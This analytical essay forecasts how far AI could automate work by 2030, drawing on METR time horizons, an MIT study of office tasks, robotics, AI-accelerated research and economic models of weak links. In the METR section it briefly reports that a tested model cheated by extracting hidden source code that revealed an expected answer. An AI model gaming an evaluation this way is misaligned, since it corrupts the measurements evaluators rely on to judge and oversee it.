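Josef Urban, who built the Flyspeck prover with Kaliszyk, made dated forecasts in 2014 and offered to bet up to €10,000 on them. One was that by 2024 programs would be able to prove 60% of the theorems in Flyspeck and in Mizar, another library of computer-checked mathematics. Programs could then prove about 40% of each. The share for Mizar had been about 14% in 2003, and a straight line through those two points reaches 64% in 2024. *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50* (2023) reports that a related system passed 66% on a comparable library in 2017 or 2018. It also reports that Urban's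 group had largely reached the target on Mizar by 2023, though with more modern hardware than the bet allowed.

Urban also bet that by 2039 computers would correctly translate half of the main statements in master's-level textbooks into formal mathematics. Nobody seems to have run that exact test, but in 2026, 13 years before his date, LeanMarathon produced complete formal proofs when given two research papers and a list of the theorems to prove. This doesn't make him wrong, because his bet only set a deadline. It does suggest that he was much better at predicting the next ten years of theorem provers than the arrival of a different kind of system. In a mailing-list exchange, *Talk on Formal Verification* (2016), he called one of his bets a "wild guess" based on current results, the recent pace of improvement and the ideas that researchers were about to try.

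Most of the ideas behind today's AI systems were known in 2014. The first paper on attention had just come out, DeepMind had used reinforcement learning to train a network to play Atari games, and researchers had written about software agents for decades. An informed person could have predicted better translation and game-playing from these, but would have found it much harder to predict that a network trained to guess the next word would also write software and prove theorems. In 2013 the mathematician Timothy Gowers helped write a program that solved only problems mathematicians would call very routine, and little published at the time suggested that AI would earn a Mathematical Olympiad medal 12 years later.

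### Benchmarks wear out faster

Over the seven years of the ImageNet competition, the winning error halved about every 23 months. FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems, was almost completely solved in about 14 months. The best model solved about 5% of it in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The share of unsolved problems thus halved in under three months on average. Part of that gain comes from changes to the test, because during that period Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43.

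ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model scored 99.9% with software that OpenAI had designed to manage its memory.

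These are famous cases, and people remember a benchmark partly because models beat it quickly. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) finds the same tendency in a broader sample of 60 benchmarks. It counts a benchmark as saturated when it no longer separates the best models. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. If the newer ones were a year old on average, and benchmarks had always saturated at that rate, about 94% would be saturated after five years. The actual figure is far lower, so older benchmarks probably saturated more slowly when they were new.

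Another explanation, though, is that some benchmarks are too easy from the start. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls a test already dead if the top model scores 80% at launch, and repeats a suggestion by Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, that designers should write questions so hard that a model three times as good would still score zero. Developers also spend far more on beating benchmarks than they did in 2012. This matters less than it seems to for a forecast of automation, since they can spend the same money on commercially valuable tasks. But much office work lacks the quick, reliable checks that mathematics and computer games have.

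### Earlier spans of twelve years

AI has moved more slowly in the past. The field took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By 1968 programs could prove theorems in logic, play draughts decently and solve algebra problems stated in simple English. Several of the founders expected machines to match people within a generation. But machine translation had already disappointed its sponsors, and the US government cut most of its funding after a critical report in 1966.

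Between 1968 and 1980, AI researchers kept to much the same approach, writing rules by hand for a machine to search through. This worked in tiny artificial worlds but failed outside them because the number of possibilities grew too quickly. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a scathing review of the field for Britain's research council, which then withdrew support from most AI research in the country. The US defence research agency also cut its AI funding. People in the field call this period of cuts the first AI winter.

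Funding returned around 1980 with expert systems, which applied hundreds or thousands of rules that programmers had learned from human specialists. Some saved their owners millions of dollars a year, but they were expensive to maintain and failed on cases the rules did not cover. The market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987. Japan's ten-year programme to build intelligent computers ended in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals, and by then the second AI winter had begun.

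Between 1992 and 2004, AI researchers were replacing handwritten rules with statistics learned from data, first in speech recognition and then in translation. To outsiders the period looked quiet, apart from IBM's Deep Blue defeating the world chess champion in 1997. The shift to statistics lasted, but it had not gone far by 2004. When the US defence research agency held a desert race for driverless vehicles that March, the best one covered about seven miles of a course of more than 140.

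Someone who expected the next twelve years of AI progress to resemble the previous twelve would have been too optimistic in 1968 and too pessimistic in 2004. Another AI winter before 2030 is possible, since both earlier ones began when sponsors lost confidence and today's developers depend heavily on investors. It would slow new research, but firms could keep using existing models as long as revenue from them covered their running costs.

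### Twelve years and four

The pace is faster partly because of growth in the computing power used for training. Epoch AI estimates that this grew four- to fivefold a year for notable models between 2010 and May 2024, and notes that growth before 2010 was markedly different. At a constant rate, the amount of computing power used would differ enormously between the two horizons.

| Growth per year | After 4 years | After 12 years |
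|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 256 times | 17 million times |
| 5 times | 625 times | 244 million times |

AI developers have recently experienced an increase comparable to one of several hundred times. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations for GPT-3 in 2020, 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok 4's total is about 1,700 times GPT-3's, an increase that took roughly five years. But nobody has seen what a model can do with 17 million times the computing power of today's models.

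Errors in the growth rate also compound. Fivefold annual growth produces a total 2.4 times as large as fourfold growth after four years, and almost 15 times as large after twelve. A forecaster in June 2020 would have been much less certain of the rate. Epoch AI calculates that the data available then would have supported growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models in general or 6.9 times a year for the largest ones. Totals projected from those two rates differ by a factor of 22 after four years and about 10,000 after twelve.

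The trend may not hold even for four years. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the computing power used to train the largest models has grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020, partly because training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year. Runs much longer than a year seem unlikely. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else made up for it, growth would slow to about 3.4-fold a year. Over four years, computing power would then grow about 140-fold instead of 530-fold.

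A forecast for 2038 therefore has to cover methods that nobody has invented yet, at a scale nobody has tried. Anyone who is sure whether AI will do most work by then is claiming to know things that a careful observer in 2014 did not know about 2026. The four years to the end of 2030 are easier to forecast. Most of the AI in use in 2018 relied on ideas published by the end of 2014, including deep networks for images and attention for translation. A forecaster in 2014 who assumed that those would improve and spread would have done fairly well.

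Four-year forecasts can still be wrong. In December 2022, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old, a forecaster could see what transformers and large-scale pretraining could do, but would probably not have counted on reinforcement learning on reasoning, and so would have expected too little progress in mathematics and programming by 2026. Ideas also become products faster than they used to. Attention took eight years to reach the public in ChatGPT, while the Olympiad medal came ten months after o1. A method that nobody has published yet could therefore still change what software can do by 2030. It would have less time to change physical work, which also requires building robots.

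## What present trends imply AI could do by 2030

Forecasts four years ahead usually rely on trend extrapolation, which means fitting a line to measurements taken at several dates and extending it. The measured quantity must be able to keep growing, which rules out most benchmarks because models soon solve nearly every question on them. METR instead measures the length of tasks AI can complete. MIT FutureTech, a research group, measures how often AI does ordinary office tasks well enough for an employer to use the result.

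### METR's time horizon

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

To calculate it, METR first times people with relevant expertise on each task. The tasks in the original set took them between one second and 16 hours, and all came from software engineering or research, as METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges. METR then runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

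probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and k sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which that probability is one half.

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a revised set of tasks. The first four values below come from that revision. A correction in March lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. The last value comes from METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

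| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon grew at least 274-fold in the three years from the first row to the last, so it doubled every 4.4 months or faster.

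The last two values are the least certain. For Opus 4.6, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and the newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR staff called the estimate "extremely noisy". To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, but the newest models fail very few. If a model solves most of the 16-hour tasks, its horizon lies beyond the longest task in the set, and a couple of lucky runs can move the estimate by many hours. METR therefore calls values above 16 hours unreliable with this task set.

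Cheating makes the problem worse. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how it treated runs with cheating.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

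### Extending the line to 2030

METR has published several doubling times, which differ mainly in the models they cover. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will double about eight times in the 57 months from March 2026 to the end of 2030, growing from 16 hours to roughly 4,500, or two years of 40-hour weeks. If it doubles every four months, it will double about 14 times and reach 150 years of 40-hour weeks.

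| Doubling time | Models it was fitted to | Horizon at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | since 2019, original estimate | 2 working years |
| 196.5 days | since 2019, revised | 3.5 working years |
| 130.8 days | since 2023, revised | 76 working years |
| 4 months | 2024 only, original estimate | 150 working years |
| 89 days | since 2024, revised | 5,700 working years |

No one works on a single task for 150 years, so a company would divide a project of that size among hundreds of people, who would spend much of their time coordinating. METR's original tasks involved no coordination. Even tasks much shorter than a human career would be too long for METR to time a person doing them.

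For most office work, it hardly matters whether the horizon is two years or 150. In the MIT study, half of the assignments take a person 2.75 hours or less, and nine in ten take no more than 25 hours. If length were the only obstacle, a model with a 16-hour horizon would already have a better than even chance of completing most of them.

Two other obstacles matter more. One is reliability, since few employers would accept work that is wrong half the time. The psychologist Gary Marcus makes this complaint about METR's graph in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, where he calls 50% "a low bar". The first version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that horizons for 80% success were about five times shorter than those for 50%. On a logistic curve with that slope, the horizon for 95% success would be about 30 times shorter than the one for 50%, or about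 half an hour for a model whose 50% horizon is 16 hours.

However, requiring 95% success instead of 50% would delay the trend by only about 20 months at the fast rate or 34 months at the slow one, because a factor of 30 in task length is about five doublings. This calculation relies on the far end of the curve, where METR has little data. A few faulty tasks are also enough to keep every model's measured success below 95%.

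The other obstacle is that real work differs from METR's tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points to differences that METR itself lists. A computer can score every METR task, no other agents compete or cooperate with the model, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. This affects the level of the trend more than its slope, because if everyone had taken twice as long, every model's horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. The differences from real work are more serious. METR's first paper found that models succeeded much less often on "messier" tasks. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful.

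### Six thousand office tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, started from ordinary jobs instead. They used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists 18,786 tasks people do across occupations. They used GPT-4 to select the tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, which left 62.6%. GPT-5 then turned these into concrete assignments of about 150 words, each containing all the information needed to complete it.

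The study tested 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Their answers were up to 700 words long. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation graded the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. The July 2026 version covers 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 grades. A grade of 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits, but it meets only the task's minimum requirements. Across all models, 60% of answers reached that grade. About 50% reached 8, the quality of an average worker's answer, and 27% reached 9, better than average.

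The title describes two ways automation could arrive. If success falls steeply as tasks get longer, each new model suddenly masters a band of tasks that earlier ones nearly always failed, like a crashing wave. If the curve is flat, success rises slowly on all tasks at once, like a tide. Mertens and colleagues found a flat curve, with the success rate falling by only about 6.6 percentage points from its average of 60% when a task takes ten times as long. They ran the same calculation on METR's data and got a slope four times as steep.

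They found that neither METR's very short tasks nor errors in people's time estimates came close to explaining the difference. Their preferred explanation is that METR's tasks are more deterministic. One wrong line can stop a program from running, but a manager may not mind a slightly clumsy paragraph in a training plan.

### The projection by hand

The forecast for 2030 comes from one equation, which Mertens and colleagues fitted to the best models of each period. It predicts the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the number of successes per failure. With time in minutes, the unit that reproduces their published success rates, it reads:

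log-odds = 0.438 − 0.308 × log₁₀(minutes) + 0.411 × (years since January 2023)

The median assignment takes 2.75 hours, or 165 minutes, and the base-10 logarithm of 165 is 2.22. At the start of 2030, seven years after January 2023, the log-odds of success are 0.438 − 0.683 + 2.877 = 2.63. Raising e to that power gives about 13.9 successes per failure, or a 93% success rate. The same calculation works for the shortest and longest tasks in the data, excluding the most extreme 1% at each end.

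| Time a person needs | April 2024 | Start of 2030 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 67% | 96% | 97% |
| 2.75 hours | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 120 hours | 44% | 89% | 93% |

These figures are close to the 88% to 97% that Mertens and colleagues report for 2030. Nearly all of the rise comes from the last term of the equation, which makes the odds of success grow by about 50% a year. During the period they studied, that growth halved the failure rate every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

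Even if the pace of progress had halved after August 2025, when the newest model in the study came out, success on the median task would still reach 87% by the end of 2030. But the projection extrapolates more than five years from just over two years of data, and it assumes that success keeps following a logistic curve as it rises. Mertens and colleagues got similar results with another S-shaped curve.

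Their equation also shows how misleading task length can be as a measure of progress. In their data, the length of task that models can handle at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than most of METR's estimates. It grows this quickly because success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, so a slight improvement lets models do as well on ten-hour tasks as they used to do on one-hour tasks. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track success on tasks of a fixed length, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year over the same period.

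The 95% applies only to the tasks left after GPT-4 removed more than a third of O*NET's tasks as unsuitable for language models, so it is not the share of all work that AI could do in 2030. If AI succeeded at 95% of the remaining tasks, it would cover about 59% of all the tasks on the list, and many of those are only partly text. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate of any job family, 69%, but the models did only the written part of those jobs and none of the physical work.

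The share of a job's tasks that AI could help with can also differ greatly from the share of working hours those tasks take up. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, give the example of massage therapists, for whom language models could help with 44% of tasks, such as keeping treatment records, but those tasks take up an estimated 16% of their time. Measuring exposure by hours instead of tasks gives a lower figure for most occupations but a higher one for the most exposed, which tend to be analytical jobs.

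Raising the standard of success lowers the projection for 2030 only slightly, to between 85% and 96% for work of average quality and between 78% and 91% for better-than-average work. The format of the test is a bigger concern, because each assignment arrived complete and the model replied once, in text. The study didn't test whether a model could find the relevant files, work out what the client meant and use several programs, as a real employee has to. Mertens and colleagues describe their projection as an upper bound because they expect growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms to slow down.

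### Whole projects

Tests of finished work give very different results depending on what they count as success. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them. GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, and in some occupations they preferred the AI's more than half the time. The Remote Labor Index, also from 2025, uses complex projects collected from freelancers and counts a project as a success only if the AI completes all of it to a standard a client would accept. AI agents met that standard on fewer than 3% of the projects. Both figures are about a year old, and today's models probably do better on each test.

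The two results can be reconciled. Suppose a project has 20 parts and a client rejects it if any part is wrong. A model that gets each part right 84% of the time will complete only 3% of such projects. At 95% it will complete 36%, and at 99% it will complete 82%. Scores on whole projects can therefore stay near zero for years while models improve steadily, then rise quickly. A low score on the Remote Labor Index is good evidence that AI could not replace freelancers in 2025, but weak evidence about whether it could do so by 2030.

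Somerstep and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own test of one model, Kimi K2.5, on almost 5,000 simulated office scenarios. The model usually followed the right sequence of steps, with an average rating of about four out of five, but got only about 60% of the individual software commands right. These numbers are rough because the same model wrote the scenarios and simulated the office software.

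AI companies now publish data on how well agents do their employees' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The October agents did better on these longer tasks than the March agents did on tasks half as long, so the task length agents could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's original trend. Some of the gain may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

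On a METR-style curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon should complete about 80% of three-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam's main argument against the graph is that agents fall far short of this. He calculates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and that agents at Google do so only on tasks of nine minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

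Part of the gap comes from how METR times people. A programmer who already knows the code may finish up to ten times faster than the skilled outsiders METR employs, so a company's "two-hour task" can be much harder than METR's. The rest of the gap is probably due to the messiness of the tasks. But the factor of 33 overstates how far behind the agents are, because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, and so a moderately lower success rate translates into a much shorter task length. Four months is also a short period from which to conclude that a trend has slowed.

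### Robots

None of these measurements covers physical work, although Khosla's 80% depends on it. Robotics has no trend line comparable to METR's.

One theoretical reason to expect robots to lag is Moravec's paradox, the long-standing observation that machines struggle with things people find easy, such as gripping a cup, and do well at things people find hard, such as chess. One explanation is that movement and perception evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while mathematical ability has had very little time to evolve. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) scored about 19,000 O*NET tasks using this idea, the amount of training data available for each task, and how much the task depends on knowledge that people can't put into words. Maintenance, farming and construction scored as the hardest to automate, and management and science among the easiest. The scores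 come from a language model applying a theory, and they rank tasks by difficulty without predicting when they will be automated.

The best evidence on robots in late 2026 is still the modest laboratory results described earlier, such as a 72% success rate on short tasks that need two arms. Nobody has shown that robots can improve as fast as language models did in the MIT study, where the failure rate halved every two and a half years. If they did, that robot would succeed about 91% of the time by the end of 2030, and would complete ten such tasks in a row 38% of the time. A warehouse could use a machine like that if someone stood by to help it, but a care home probably couldn't.

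### When AI speeds up AI research

The extrapolations so far assume that AI keeps improving at a steady rate. Progress could speed up if AI does more of the research that produces the next models, a process called recursive self-improvement.

The most detailed evidence comes from the METR study mentioned earlier, for which METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October. METR estimated that, for well-defined tasks, Anthropic's pace of improvement in October 2026 was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. If both estimates are right, Anthropic would have been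 improving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR also warned that the measure covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at as much as 12 times, because when one person writes code faster, the whole company doesn't speed up by the same amount.

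There are other explanations for the acceleration. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is convinced that AI is already speeding up research, but he concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the evidence is much weaker without Anthropic's unreleased models. He writes that, on public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

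Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On OpenAI's own version of this index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's rate is 17% faster. The same article reports that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run but only 25% of jobs writing the software that serves models to users.

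AI has probably begun to speed up AI research, by somewhere between OpenAI's figure of 17% and Anthropic's figure of a doubling. It is much less clear whether the effect will keep growing. METR found no major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment and had little confidence in that finding.

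Faster AI research would change the 2030 forecast for office tasks only slightly. If the trend in the MIT study doubled in speed from the end of 2026, success on the median task would reach 99% by the end of 2030 instead of 95%. Employers would benefit from having to correct one answer in 100 instead of one in 20, but the models would be getting better at tasks they can mostly do already. Faster research would change the overall forecast more if it produced capable robots or better judgement, though the evidence that it would is discouraging. For example, choosing which research to pursue takes judgement, and it offers none of the quick checks that reinforcement learning relies on.

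### Slower inputs, and a model of the whole economy

Progress could also slow. Apart from the limits on power, chips and finance discussed earlier, recent models may have benefited from a gain developers can make only once. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post written after METR's January revision, argues that the horizon grew so quickly because developers were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base. It predicts slower growth once this training takes up a sizeable share of their computing power.

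Suppose, for illustration, that reinforcement learning uses 5% of a developer's computing power and grows tenfold a year, while the total grows fourfold. Its share rises to 12.5% after one year, 31% after two and 78% after three. Another tenfold increase in the fourth year would require almost twice as much computing power as the developer has. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total. If this is what happened after 2024, METR's seven-month doubling time is a better guide to 2030 than its four-month one.

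Epoch AI's GATE model is designed to connect such inputs to automation across the whole economy. In the model, investment pays for chips and for research into better algorithms. These determine "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The model converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do. Automating a task also requires enough chips to run the AI, so automation can lag behind what the best AI could do. Automated tasks raise output, some of the extra output goes into more chips and research, and the cycle repeats.

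The date of automation depends mainly on how much effective compute it would take to automate everything, which nobody knows. In a simplified model, the share of tasks AI can do rises evenly with each tenfold increase in effective compute, from none at 10²⁵ operations to all at 10³⁵. If the best models are at 10²⁷ now and effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI can do half of all tasks in three years. If full automation takes 10⁴⁰ operations instead, AI reaches the halfway point in five and a half years. These numbers are invented, but real estimates of the compute required also differ by many powers of ten.

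The other important assumption is how fast effective compute grows. GATE assumes that investors foresee the profits from automation and spend accordingly, which can imply far more investment than any company has made so far. In the simplified version, if effective compute grew only fourfold a year, automating half of all tasks would take five years with the lower requirement and just over nine with the higher one.

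## From capable AI to automated work

The price of an AI system is often a small part of the cost of handing a task over to it. Suppose an employee at a tax firm earns $40 an hour and spends two hours on each return, so each return costs $80 in wages. An AI system prepares one for $2. The employee spends 15 minutes checking it, which costs $10, and one return in 20 is so bad that she redoes it by hand, which adds an average of $4 per return. The firm now pays $16 per return instead of $80, and human time falls from 120 minutes to 21.

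Suppose that one return in 200 goes out with a serious mistake that she would not have made herself, and that each mistake costs the firm $10,000 in penalties and lost clients. That adds $50 to the average cost of a return and cancels most of the saving. Halving these mistakes would save the firm $25 a return, while making the AI free would save $2.

Firms that don't use AI give reasons that fit this example. In August 2026 the New York Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, asked local businesses why they had not adopted AI. More than a third worried about privacy or security, and a similar share about accuracy. About a third lacked staff with the right skills, and cost was the least common reason.

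Cost may matter more for harder work. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, points out that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at tasks such as researching a report online. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on longer tasks, because agents generate a lot of text per action. Prices have fallen a lot since he wrote that, so his argument is somewhat weaker now.

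Even when a machine is cheaper than a worker, the savings can take years to build up. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume that a firm replaces a worker on a task as soon as a machine can do it for slightly less. The firm saves almost nothing at first, but its savings grow as the machine improves faster than the worker would have.

The firm also has to reorganise to get back the 99 minutes per return. It must give the AI access to clients' files, decide who answers for the result, and either find the employee other work or let her go. A study of real tax firms suggests this happens slowly. A German government research institute rates 100% of a tax clerk's core tasks and 62% of a tax adviser's as automatable with existing technology. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) showed these ratings to randomly chosen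 tax advisers, who had on average guessed lower. The advisers raised their estimates and expected higher profits, but they didn't change their hiring plans or post fewer vacancies.

Regulation explains part of this. A fee schedule largely fixes what German tax advisers charge, so a firm that saves time can't use the savings to undercut its rivals. It earns more by having the same clerks serve more clients. Clerks had also been hard to find for years, which gave firms another reason to keep theirs. The study ran from November 2024 to April 2025, before agents were very good at office work. But software could do most bookkeeping and payroll even before generative AI, and German firms still employ people to run it.

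### One task left in ten

The tasks that AI can't do limit the gains from automating the others. If handling an insurance claim involves ten tasks that take equally long, and AI takes over nine of them at no cost, each worker can handle ten times as many claims, but no more, because the tenth task takes as long as before.

If the number of claims stays the same, the office now needs one person instead of ten. All ten keep their jobs only if the number of claims rises tenfold, which is unlikely because cheaper processing doesn't cause more car accidents.

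In a job made up of ten equally long tasks, automating the first raises output per person by only 11%. Automating the ninth doubles it, from five times the original level to ten. Automating the tenth removes the need for people. Steady progress in AI could therefore have little visible effect on an office for years and then a very large one. Checking the AI's work delays the large effect further. If a person spends a tenth of the old time checking each automated task, automating nine tasks raises output per person only about fivefold instead of tenfold.

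Jones and Tonetti apply the same idea to the whole economy. They call the tasks "weak links", after the chain that is only as strong as its weakest one. In their model, the gain from automating some tasks perfectly, so that machines do an unlimited amount of them for free, is

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of national income that paid for those tasks before. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is zero, tasks are useful only in fixed proportions, like the wheels and steering wheel on a car. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3.

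Workers earn about two-thirds of US national income, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer. That makes s one-third and 1 / (1 − s) equal to 1.5. With σ at 0.3, unlimited free cognitive work would multiply output by 1.5 to the power of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 1.19, making the economy only 19% larger (the paper gives 18%). If σ were 0.5, the gain would be 50%, and at 0.75 output would more than triple. Nobody has measured σ for an economy in which AI does all the cognitive work, so the 19% estimate is less certain than it looks.

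The formula also holds the amount of physical and personal work fixed, as if no office workers moved into it, whereas in the claims office everyone moved to the tenth task. If former office workers took up building, nursing and teaching, output would rise by more than 19%.

AI can displace many workers without raising output much, though people sometimes cite results like this as evidence that it won't disrupt the labour market. In this calculation, the economy grows by less than a fifth while machines take over work that earned people a third of national income. Weak links raise the pay of people who do the remaining tasks, but those may not be the people whose tasks were automated.

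### Weak links over time

To estimate how fast the links disappear, Jones and Tonetti first measured past automation. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, which tasks US businesses had automated in each period. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means they took over more than two-thirds of the tasks that people still did in 1950. Employment grew throughout this period. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and some of their results change a good deal if the true rate of automation was half as high.

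They then ran two versions of the model forward. In the first, machines keep improving relative to people at the historical rate for US business as a whole, 3.6% a year. Economic growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. In the second, machines improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5% a year. Growth then exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If people can automate every task, output becomes infinite just before 2060, a sign that the model no longer describes a real economy. If 3% of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people improve at those tasks.

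*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. Economists treat them as a serious constraint, while many AI researchers expect machines to do the remaining tasks soon too. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) takes the second view and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones will consider. The model can't settle this, because it takes the speed of automation from past data. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) accepts that growth could accelerate enormously, but only once machines have automated the vast majority of the weak links, "which delays the large gains."

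Physical work is the obvious bottleneck to automation by 2030, given the state of robotics. In office work, the most likely bottlenecks are choosing what to do and taking responsibility for it. Both could remain bottlenecks for a long time for legal reasons, even if AI became good at them.

### The productivity J-curve

Firms that adopt a major technology often look less productive at first. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. A firm that reorganises around a new technology spends money and working hours on training, new procedures and cleaning up its data. National statistics mostly leave out these investments because they produce nothing a firm can sell. Measured output therefore falls while firms invest and rises when the investments pay off, forming a J shape.

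A firm with 100 employees and sales of $10 million might assign ten of them to redesign its work around AI for a year. If the other 90 each sell as much as before, sales fall to $9 million and measured productivity drops by 10%, although the firm is developing valuable new procedures. The next year all 100 do ordinary work, the new procedures make them 20% more productive, and sales reach $12 million. Someone who looked only at the first year would conclude that AI had made the firm less productive. The gains from electricity took decades to appear.

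Weak productivity numbers are consistent with the J-curve defence of AI, but they are equally consistent with a technology that doesn't do much. One way to tell the two apart is to check whether firms are investing. Human Progress' *Regional businesses are adopting AI without widespread layoffs* quotes the New York Fed's researchers, who describe local firms' spending on AI as generally modest and its use as concentrated among a small share of workers. If that is typical, most firms haven't started the reorganisation that is supposed to cause the dip in the J, which makes a large payoff before 2030 less likely.

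### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau has the best running record of AI adoption. Every two weeks it asks roughly 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks, and its figures go back to 2023. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) explains that in November 2025 the Bureau broadened its question from the use of AI in "producing goods or services" to its use in "any of its business functions". More firms say yes to the broader question, so figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

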